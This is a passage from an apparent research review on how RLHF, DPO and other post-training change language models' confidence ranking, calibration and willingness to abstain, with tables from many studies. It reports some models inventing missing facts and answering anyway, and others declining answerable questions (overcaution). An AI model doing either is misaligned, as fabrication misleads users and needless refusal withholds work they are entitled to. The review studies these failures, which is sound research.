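Reply length could also help a score detect errors if a chat model writes more when it is wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found this pattern in Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO from Mistral 7B. Its correct answers averaged 29 tokens and its wrong ones 41, whereas both averaged about 3 in the base model. However, Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that reply length predicted errors well on GSM8K (AUROC 0.85) but not on factual questions. A length-corrected likelihood for Llama 2, before and after RLHF, would help decide between these explanations, but Tomani and colleagues do not report one.

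Whatever the cause, after RLHF a filter that uses the probabilities of a single TriviaQA answer ranks almost as well as semantic entropy, so an operator can avoid generating the extra samples that semantic entropy requires.

### The accuracy-rejection curves

On TriviaQA, the RLHF model answers 84.4% of questions correctly when it answers everything. Withholding the 5% of answers with the highest semantic entropy raises accuracy to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raises it to 92.6%.

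For every 1,000 questions, the model gets 844 right and 156 wrong. If the filter withholds 50 answers, about 23 of them are errors, compared with 8 if it chose at random. If it withholds 250, it removes about 100 errors, nearly two thirds of the total, but also about 150 correct answers. A perfect ranking would put all 156 errors among those 250.

Tomani and colleagues give the area under the curve (AUARC) for both models on two question sets:

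| Question set | AUARC, base | AUARC, RLHF | Change in area | Change in semantic-entropy AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| SciQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

The AUROC values suggest that TriviaQA is better evidence than SciQA that RLHF improves abstention, even though the SciQA curve rises and the TriviaQA curve does not. As in the ten-question example, the area under a curve can rise simply because a model gets more questions right.

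A rough calculation shows how much of the SciQA rise better ranking could explain. For a model with starting accuracy a, a random filter gives an expected area of a. A perfect filter gives the average height of the ceiling described earlier, which is

$$a - a\ln a$$

Ranking can therefore add at most −a ln a to the area, which never exceeds 0.37. A filter achieves roughly 2 × AUROC − 1 of that maximum gain, although the exact share depends on where the errors fall. An increase of 0.01 in AUROC therefore adds less than 0.01 to the area, while the SciQA area rose by 0.06.

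Most of the rise must come from more answers marked correct or from fewer errors near the top of the ranking. By the same approximation, raising starting accuracy from about 64% to 71% would be enough. These estimates assume that the published AUROCs and areas describe the same models and the same confidence score.

An increase of that size could have come from RLHF making the model use the reference wording more often, with no change in its knowledge of science. Tomani and colleagues checked their matching rule against human judgement on 200 SciQA replies. People accepted 77.0% and the rule accepted 65.0%, so the rule rejected at least 24 replies that people accepted, about a third of those it marked wrong.

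The rule is still far better than strict matching, which accepted only 2.5% of the SciQA replies. On TriviaQA, the rule's result was 85.0%, close to the 87.5% from human judgement.

On TriviaQA, by contrast, confidence ranks the answers better after RLHF, but the area stays at 0.94. The approximation gives the same area for the RLHF model, which is some reassurance that it is usable. The base model, with an AUROC of 0.78, would need a starting accuracy of about 87% to reach that area, a few points above the RLHF model's 84.4%. Better ranking may have made up for slightly lower accuracy after RLHF. A chat model that sometimes declines to answer could produce this pattern, because the matching rule counts "I don't know" as an error.

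If the RLHF curve starts lower but has the same area under it, it must be higher somewhere else. The better model would then depend on how many answers the operator is willing to withhold.

Some errors also remain near the top of the RLHF model's ranking. A curve that passes through the three published TriviaQA points and has an area of 0.94 must average about 96% accuracy after the filter withholds the first quarter of answers. Some of the other 4% could be grading mistakes. The human check implies that the grading rule wrongly rejects at least 25 of every 1,000 answers, and only about 56 apparent errors remain after the filter withholds 250 of those answers.

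Neither question set shows RLHF improving both the ranking and the area under the curve. On SciQA, the gain in area comes mostly from accuracy, as measured by the matching rule. On TriviaQA, the improved ranking is evidence in favour of RLHF, but the chat model's curve was not better overall.

### Hedge words and unanswerable questions

Tomani and colleagues also used the SelfAware dataset to test whether the hedge-word count could distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones on similar subjects. The count had an AUROC of 0.69 in the base model and 0.75 after RLHF. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 in both.

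With the RLHF model, a filter based on hedge words can catch nearly half of the unanswerable questions, but it also withholds replies to 10% of the answerable ones. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. If 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the filter catches about 25 of them and also withholds replies to 95 answerable questions.

The count is almost useless for detecting ordinary factual errors. Its mean AUROC over the five question sets was 0.54 before RLHF and 0.53 after it. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.56 to 0.51. On CoQA it fell from 0.60 to 0.43, so after RLHF, correct CoQA answers tended to contain more hedging than wrong ones. StrategyQA was an exception, where it rose from 0.52 to 0.64.

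The difference follows from the average counts. The RLHF model used an average of 4.79 hedge words per reply to unanswerable questions, 1.92 when it got an answerable question wrong, and 1.67 across all answerable questions. It hedged much more when a question had no answer, but hardly more than usual when it was wrong. The base model behaved similarly, with 4.41 hedge words for unanswerable questions and 1.75 for wrong answers, so RLHF strengthened an existing tendency.

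The three scores based on probabilities have the opposite weakness. When Tomani and colleagues used them to distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones that the RLHF model got wrong, their AUROCs were between 0.44 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The hedge-word score reached 0.72. A system that needs to withhold both wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions would have to use both kinds of score.

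### Limits of the Llama 2 comparison

The comparison covers one family of models from one developer. On factual questions, it cannot separate the effect of human preferences from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The tests on harmful requests offer a hint by comparing the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 7B with Vicuna, which other developers fine-tuned on about 125,000 shared conversations. On AttaQ, a set of hostile prompts, single-answer likelihood separated safe from unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.43 for the base model, 0.44 for Vicuna and 0.78 for the RLHF model. On AutoDAN, another such set, the values were 0.54, 0.68 and 0.99 in the same order.

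SFT alone evidently did not produce the whole effect. But Vicuna's training data differed from Meta's, and refusals are distinctive text that a chat model may write with high probability. The result does not apply to wrong answers about trivia.

Tomani and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their AUROC or AUARC values. In a test of 1,000 questions, an AUROC of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.016, so chance could easily produce the SciQA change of 0.01. The changes on TriviaQA and CoQA would probably be too large to attribute to chance in a test of that size.

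The AUROC table also does not list the model size. Tomani and colleagues describe the RLHF model's advantage on likelihood as slight in their charts for the 70-billion-parameter models. That fits poorly with the table's rise from 0.61 to 0.80, so the table may be for a smaller model.

### Newer models

A later study repeats the main comparison on newer models and finds the opposite trend. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, set out to compare ways of sampling answers, but they ran every method on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. These are their prediction rejection ratios, averaged over six question sets, with error margins:

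| Model | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, instruct | Sequence probability, base | Sequence probability, instruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.414 ± 0.019 | 0.376 ± 0.025 | 0.410 ± 0.019 | 0.344 ± 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.401 ± 0.023 | 0.293 ± 0.024 | 0.471 ± 0.023 | 0.292 ± 0.022 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.319 ± 0.031 | 0.299 ± 0.058 | 0.376 ± 0.030 | 0.289 ± 0.067 |

Both scores rank answers less well in all three instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. For Gemma, the drop is far larger than the margins of error. For semantic entropy in Llama and Qwen, the margins overlap, so ranking quality may not have changed. If answers were graded only as right or wrong, the Llama values for semantic entropy would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.69, a small loss. The method that worked best on all three base models, which measures disagreement among the most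 probable answers, fell more, from 0.543 to 0.417 in Llama and from 0.650 to 0.252 in Gemma.

Sequence probability is the same kind of score as the single-answer likelihood that improved so much in Llama 2. The set-up may explain the reversal. Fadeeva and colleagues limited answers to 20 tokens or fewer and gave worked examples for five of the six question sets, which would stop a base model from rambling. If the gain in Llama 2 came from less rambling, it should disappear under these conditions, as it did. The token limit might also have cut off some of the chat models' replies and made them harder to grade.

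However, the averages mix different tasks. TriviaQA and WebQuestions test recall of facts, two other datasets supply a text, and two are multiple-choice. Like the Llama 2 study, the comparison also measures the combined effect of all training after the base model. This comparison is good evidence that the Llama 2 result does not generalise to every chat model, but weaker evidence about uncertain facts.

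According to Liu, training could damage semantic entropy by making all the sampled answers to a question agree, even when they are wrong, so a filter cannot use it to rank those questions. All ten sampled answers agreed on 1.0% of 200 TruthfulQA questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The rate was 5.5% for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. For Zephyr, it rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO, but the finished Tülu 3 model reached only 0.5%. Liu grouped answers by overlapping pairs of letters, a crude measure of meaning. Grouping by embeddings, on the full set of 790 questions, raised the rate for the instruction-tuned Qwen model from 40% to 79%. TruthfulQA also concentrates on popular misconceptions, which models are especially likely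 to repeat.

Lower diversity does not necessarily make a model worse at ranking its answers, since Llama 2 also became less diverse and still ranked its TriviaQA answers better. The effect depends on whether the model repeats its errors as consistently as its correct answers. Huang and colleagues looked for repeated errors in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. In the instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of confident errors persisted when the researchers sampled the answer again.

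They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after further training, which would make it barely better than chance. But they describe repeated sampling only for confident errors. In a separate test limited to confident answers, agreement between samples gave similar AUROCs, 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.51 therefore probably describes the answers that are hardest to filter, not the whole accuracy-rejection curve.

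Their main finding is that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after training. Because the threshold stays fixed at 0.95 while the models become more confident overall, this does not by itself show that ranking got worse. The checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B illustrate the problem:

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Coverage at the 0.95 threshold | Accuracy of confident answers |
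|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 6.8% | 96% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 14.4% | 92% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 24.1% | 88% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 28.5% | 87% |

Confident errors increased almost fourteenfold, but the number of confident answers quadrupled. A single curve could pass through all four points, so an operator who raised the confidence threshold after each training stage might have seen no loss in performance.

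For Mistral 7B, a higher threshold does not seem to be enough. The base model gave confident answers to 11% of the questions and got 96% of those right. The instruction-tuned model gave confident answers to 25% and got 75% of those right. When Huang and colleagues withheld the least confident 30% of the tuned model's confident answers, leaving about 17% of all questions, accuracy rose only to 79%. This suggests the most confident answers became less reliable.

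However, the underlying counts are inconsistent. In one table, Mistral's accuracy falls from 52.3% before training to 41.6% after it, while in a breakdown by question set, accuracy rises on both PopQA and TriviaQA. Confident answers become less accurate in both sets of counts, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

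## Calibration before and after RLHF

As the ten-question example showed, a model can keep its answers in the same order of confidence and still become badly calibrated. Most studies of real models find that chat models are overconfident while their base models are not. Fewer studies also check the order of confidence, and their results conflict.

### The early evidence

In a quick side experiment in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained some of their base models with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, then plotted the models' calibration on three sets of questions. The RLHF models were very poorly calibrated. Dividing their logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on all three sets. With two options, this temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%.

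Their explanation was that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever receives the most reward. They also warned that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared calibration before and after post-training, and again it got worse. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI did not analyse how the distribution of confidence had changed. Few developers have published such a comparison since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers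 working on open models.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF models often state better-calibrated confidence than their own probabilities provide. Most of the models they tested did not reveal token probabilities, so they drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. These are their results on TriviaQA, where "area" is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage:

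| Model | Calibration error, ten samples | Calibration error, stated | Area, ten samples | Area, stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence is better calibrated for all five models, but the area is smaller for three of them. For Claude 1 and Llama 2, an operator who wants to filter out wrong answers would do better to count matching samples. (The two methods don't always return the same answer, so differences in accuracy may explain part of the gap.)

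Temperature scaling helped much less with the sampled scores than it had in the study by Kadavath and colleagues, reducing the error from 0.140 to 0.097 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.151 to 0.124 for Llama 2. One likely reason is that the confidence is exactly 1 when all ten samples agree, and temperature scaling can't lower it without extra smoothing.

### Calibration over meanings

Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure it on free-form answers. They sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if this share matches how often the largest group is right.

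In one study, researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered in a few words or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly every test, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain how base models could become calibrated over meanings without being trained for it. Pretraining minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real text. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a model gives 70% of its probability to its top answer, counting all wordings with the same meaning together, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each of those wordings by 0.64, and rescaling so that all probabilities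 sum to one, lowers the 70% to 60%. The loss then rises by 0.154 on the questions where the top answer was right and falls by 0.288 on the others. On average it falls by 0.023, so correcting the model's overconfidence reduces the loss that pretraining minimises.

In general, the adjustment changes the probability of each reply z with the top meaning to

$$\tilde p(z\mid x) \propto p(z\mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)}$$

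where c is the model's confidence in that meaning and τ is any function of c with values between −1 and 1. Replies with other meanings change only through the rescaling. In the example, τ(0.7) is −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that the model learns any improvement that is easy to learn during pretraining. This improvement is easy only if the model can predict how its answers will divide among meanings before it writes the first token, because it has to start shifting probability with that token. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a ten-step maths problem, since the model generally cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

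The researchers trained small add-on networks to predict the answer distributions of Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Base models lost their calibration on maths when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K they became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

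The proof does not carry over to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because these methods do not minimise the pretraining loss. They do not reward a model for lowering its confidence from 70% to 60% when 60% is correct. The theory therefore allows miscalibration after such training but does not imply it. SFT does use the pretraining loss, so it should harm calibration less, at least on questions similar to its examples.

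A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B fits this account. The base model and the version trained with SFT alone were better calibrated than the version trained with both SFT and DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that calibration on four-option questions was poor after DPO and improved with further fine-tuning. The Mistral comparison covers versions of only one model and measures only calibration, so it doesn't show whether the ranking was preserved.

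### One training stage at a time

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the cleanest separation of ranking from calibration, though it mainly studies whether models follow stated scoring rules. Moon compared checkpoints from four training recipes whose developers have released every stage. Each model answered 500 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, four times each with the options in a different order. Confidence was the probability of the chosen letter, after the probabilities of the four letters were rescaled to sum to one. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy.

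| Recipe | Overconfidence after SFT | Overconfidence after preference optimisation | Fitted temperature, SFT → preference optimisation | Change in calibration error after scaling | Change in AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.184 | 0.262 | 2.19 → 3.57 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.103 | 0.238 | 1.49 → 2.66 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.189 | 0.252 | 2.13 → 3.12 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
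| SmolLM3 3B | 0.160 | 0.254 | 1.95 → 3.14 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

Overconfidence rose in every recipe, by 0.093 on average. Accuracy fell by only 0.005, which could be chance, so nearly all of the rise came from higher probabilities on the chosen options. Before any correction, the calibration error rose by 0.062 to 0.129.

The last two columns show that preference optimisation made the model's probabilities sharper but barely changed their ranking. AUROC hardly moved, and a single fitted temperature brought the calibration error back to about the level that the same correction gave after SFT. If preference optimisation had made the model confident about the wrong questions, AUROC would have dropped and no single temperature could have corrected the error.

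The fitted temperatures rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8, roughly as if training had multiplied the gaps between logits by that much. With two options and a factor of 1.6, a probability of 70% becomes 80% and one of 90% becomes 97%. The answer that started at 90% still ranks above the one that started at 70%, but both now pass a fixed threshold of 75%. This could also partly explain why confident errors and confident answers increased together in the Tülu 3 checkpoints discussed earlier.

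All four SFT checkpoints needed a temperature well above 1 to be calibrated, so they were already overconfident before preference training. Moon's comparison starts at SFT, so it can't show how much of that overconfidence came from SFT rather than the base model. RLVR, the last stage in three of the recipes, added another 0.01 to 0.03.

The four recipes are also not fully independent. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 in effect share a source of preference data, and OLMo 2 has nearly the same post-training recipe as Tülu 3. Averaging within each data source first, then across sources, gives a rise of 0.088, close to the simple average.

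A more awkward problem is that a chat model may be unlikely to begin its reply with a bare letter. In 37% of cases, the Tülu 3 checkpoint after DPO gave the four letters less than half of the probability in total. When Moon kept only questions where the letters had at least half both before and after, the average rise was again 0.093, but this left only 125 of the 500 questions for Tülu 3.

### From multiple choice to free-form answers

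Multiple-choice questions probably favour a stable ranking more than the usual trivia questions do. The prompt lists the options, one of which is right, and the model answers with a single token. The probability of each option's letter is also available exactly. A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, and its probability depends on habits of phrasing that RLHF changes. A filter for such answers often has to estimate confidence from a few samples.

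Sharpening can make agreement among samples a poor estimate of a model's confidence, even when it preserves the order of the underlying probabilities. Suppose the leading answers to two questions have probabilities of 99.5% and 99.9%. Ten samples will all give the leading answer about 95% of the time on the first question and 99% of the time on the second, so a filter that counts matching samples will usually score the two equally. A filter with access to the exact probabilities could still tell them apart.

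Moon has some evidence on free-form answers, from 1,000 questions in TriviaQA and PopQA. The score is P(True), which each model gives to its own answer. These are the AUROC values:

| Recipe | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

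Preference optimisation changed the score by at most 0.04, raising it in two recipes and lowering it in two. This is consistent with the multiple-choice result, although the answers themselves changed between stages. It is only a partial test, because P(True) is itself a choice between two letters, and a model could keep this ability while its sampled answers all converged on one reply.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

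Most tests of chat models use a chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The template might itself make a model overconfident. To find out, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six instruction-tuned models on MMLU with and without it, along with their base versions. These are the calibration errors, calculated over all four options:

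| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Training raised the error by 0.131 on average, and the template added 0.027. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the template raised the error almost as much as training did.

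The template matters more when someone asks the model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and then asked for confidence. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, P(True) was higher by 0.158 on average, a stated percentage by 0.181, and a verbal rating by 0.268. Calibration error was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. They found smaller differences in the same direction on MMLU questions without listed options, and GPT-5.2 also showed the effect.

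This is contrary to what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking about it.

The remedy may not improve a filter. If attributing an answer to the model raised every confidence score by the same amount, the ranking of answers would not change. The increase does seem to vary, since some wrong answers received a confidence near 0 when attributed to the user and up to 60% when attributed to the model. That could rank errors above correct answers, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would measure this ranking. They also attributed every option to the model in turn, including ones it would never have chosen, whereas a deployed filter only has to rank the answers a model actually gives.

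### Where the studies disagree

Studies disagree most about Llama 2. Tomani and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked TriviaQA answers better after RLHF. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that AUROC was lower in the chat version of Llama 2 7B than in the base version, both on 1,000 TriviaQA questions (0.792 versus 0.875) and on Natural Questions (0.681 versus 0.778). They call this measure "calibration", but AUROC measures ranking. Tian and colleagues report that RLHF generally reduced the area under the accuracy-coverage curve for the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas Tomani and colleagues found it unchanged or higher.

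The confidence score is the most likely reason. Cox and colleagues drew 12 answers per question and measured how widely the answers' embeddings spread. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes answers more alike, and a chat model's answers are already alike. Many right and wrong answers may therefore have had the same low spread.

Cox and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases supports this reading. When they asked each question in six wordings and drew two answers to each, the chat model's AUROC recovered to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, closing about half of the gap, while the base model's barely changed. The chat model had kept some information about which answers were wrong, but repeating one wording did not reveal it. The researchers interpret the result as overfitting to particular phrasings.

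The studies also differ in how they graded answers. Tomani and colleagues checked whether the reply contained the reference answer, while Cox and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge it. Without grading the same answers both ways, one can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Müller and colleagues found that agreement among samples stays calibrated after post-training, which Nakkiran and colleagues dispute. They studied long scientific answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that token probabilities concentrated on a single option. Their samples contained a chain of reasoning, and on multiple-choice sets the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the task differed a good deal from answering a trivia question in a few words.

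The two groups also summarise calibration differently. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model that is right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, 80% and 90% would have a perfect correlation, even though it is overconfident by 30 percentage points in every bin. Their finding is therefore better evidence that agreement still helps predict accuracy than that its values match accuracy.

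The usual calibration error can be low even when a model's scores are nearly constant and reveal little about any single answer. But scores that look constant on a chart can still differ in the third decimal place, and Moon's AUROC values show that sharp probabilities can remain useful.

The training recipe also matters. Müller and colleagues found that Mistral's instruction-tuned models largely avoided the concentration of probability seen in other families, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that a DPO model built on a Mistral base was badly calibrated. The two studies used different scores, but their results make it unlikely that the base model alone determines the outcome. Reasoning models also differed by developer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the probabilities collapsed onto one option, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept them more spread out and largely preserved their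 calibration.

It is also unsettled whether a single temperature is enough to correct calibration. It was enough in the tests by Kadavath and colleagues and by Moon, which both used questions with a fixed set of options. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead predict a separate temperature for each token, arguing that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier corrections on three benchmarks. If different questions need different temperatures, the correction can also change which answers a filter withholds, so some of the damage in those models may have been to how they ranked answers by confidence.

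## When the model itself says it does not know

People who use a chat assistant rarely see a confidence score, only whether the assistant answers or says it does not know. After post-training, models tend to decline more of the questions that have no answer. On ordinary factual questions, small open models seldom decline unless the prompt offers abstention as a reply. When the prompt does offer it, many of these models decline most questions, including ones they would get right.

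### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix ordinary questions with ones no model should answer outright. One such question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, are unclear, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background from maths and science problems.

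A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt, asks for the missing detail or corrects the false premise. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains on questions that call for it. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges each reply. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time and found 83% of the abstentions that people had marked.

The judge's prompt also includes a label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label can be wrong. The label could still bias the judge towards the expected verdict and make every model look better. This should affect comparisons between models less, since the same judge scores all of them.

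The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, had a recall of 0.71. Size made little difference. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints. These are the averages, with accuracy measured on the answerable questions:

| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
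| Base (Llama 3.1) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

DPO raised recall by 0.10 at both model sizes. SFT raised it by 0.08 in the larger model and barely changed it in the smaller one. This is fairly direct evidence that preference optimisation, and not only imitation of example answers, can make a model decline more of the questions it should.

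Questions with missing context were an exception. Tülu 3's post-training lowered recall on them, with a sharp drop during SFT in the 8-billion-parameter model. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contains few prompts of this kind. Training on thousands of complete maths problems with solutions gives a model little practice at detecting a missing number.

RLVR then lowered average recall by 0.02 and 0.01. The researchers suspect that rewarding checkable answers pushes the model towards definite replies. That would make sense, because Tülu 3 received no reward for admitting ignorance. But the drops are small, and the averages have no error margins.

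Some of Tülu 3's gains before RLVR may come from practice on similar questions. Its training data includes the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of prompts that a model should not simply comply with, and 7 of the benchmark's 30 test subsets come from CoCoNot. But Meta's own instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 also had higher recall than their base models, at 0.66 against 0.44 for the smaller size and 0.64 against 0.49 for the larger. Meta used repeated rounds of SFT and DPO, so this comparison does not separate their effects.

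### Reasoning models

Recall fell much further in two models that developers had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. It dropped from 0.66 in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 in DeepSeek's fine-tuned version, and from 0.71 in Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 in s1.1, an average loss of 24 percentage points. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem, even in maths and science, which their training had covered.

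When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. The written reasoning contained more doubt than the final answers did, so the models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and answered anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models.

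The 24-point loss does not show the effect of RLVR, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written, without a reinforcement learning stage of their own. OpenAI's o1, which did have such a stage, scored 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, although the two are not a matched pair. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

A larger obstacle to applying any of these results to uncertain facts is that the wording of a question doesn't show whether a particular model knows the answer. A careful reader can see from the prednisone question alone that it lacks a weight, but a question about an obscure politician's birthplace contains no such clue. The benchmark also treats every answerable question as one the model should answer, so a model that declines a trivia question it would have got wrong counts as overcautious.

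The finished Tülu 3 8B model abstained on about half of the *AbstentionBench* questions that called for abstention. But on ordinary trivia questions, Moon found that it abstained only 2% of the time when the prompt gave no scoring rule.

### Questions that have an answer

Moon studied abstention on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, using the same 12 checkpoints whose multiple-choice calibration appeared earlier. Some prompts stated a scoring rule with a threshold t, under which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. As with the earlier threshold rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above t. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average shares of 500 questions on which the checkpoints abstained:

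| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

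Other changes of wording also had large effects. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, without giving a threshold, produced an abstention rate of 55%.

The decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. Without the line, a checkpoint on average declined 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. No fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify both decisions, although the stated threshold might have changed that estimate.

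A model could also fail to follow the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that probability is 80%, the rule is to answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. In such cases, a model that followed the rule exactly would always answer at the lower threshold and never at the higher one, a change of 1 in its probability of answering. The average change was 0.037, after subtracting any change in cases where both thresholds required the same action.

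Two somewhat larger models did better on this test, Qwen3-14B with 0.46 and Phi-4 with 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers and the prompt included the "I abstain" line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Moon also cites a test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

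### Why more abstention is not better abstention

A model can raise its abstention rate by declining questions at random, so the accuracy of its remaining answers also matters. When the prompt told Moon's checkpoints never to abstain, they got about 47% of the questions right. With the "I abstain" line at t = 0.75, they answered about 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right.

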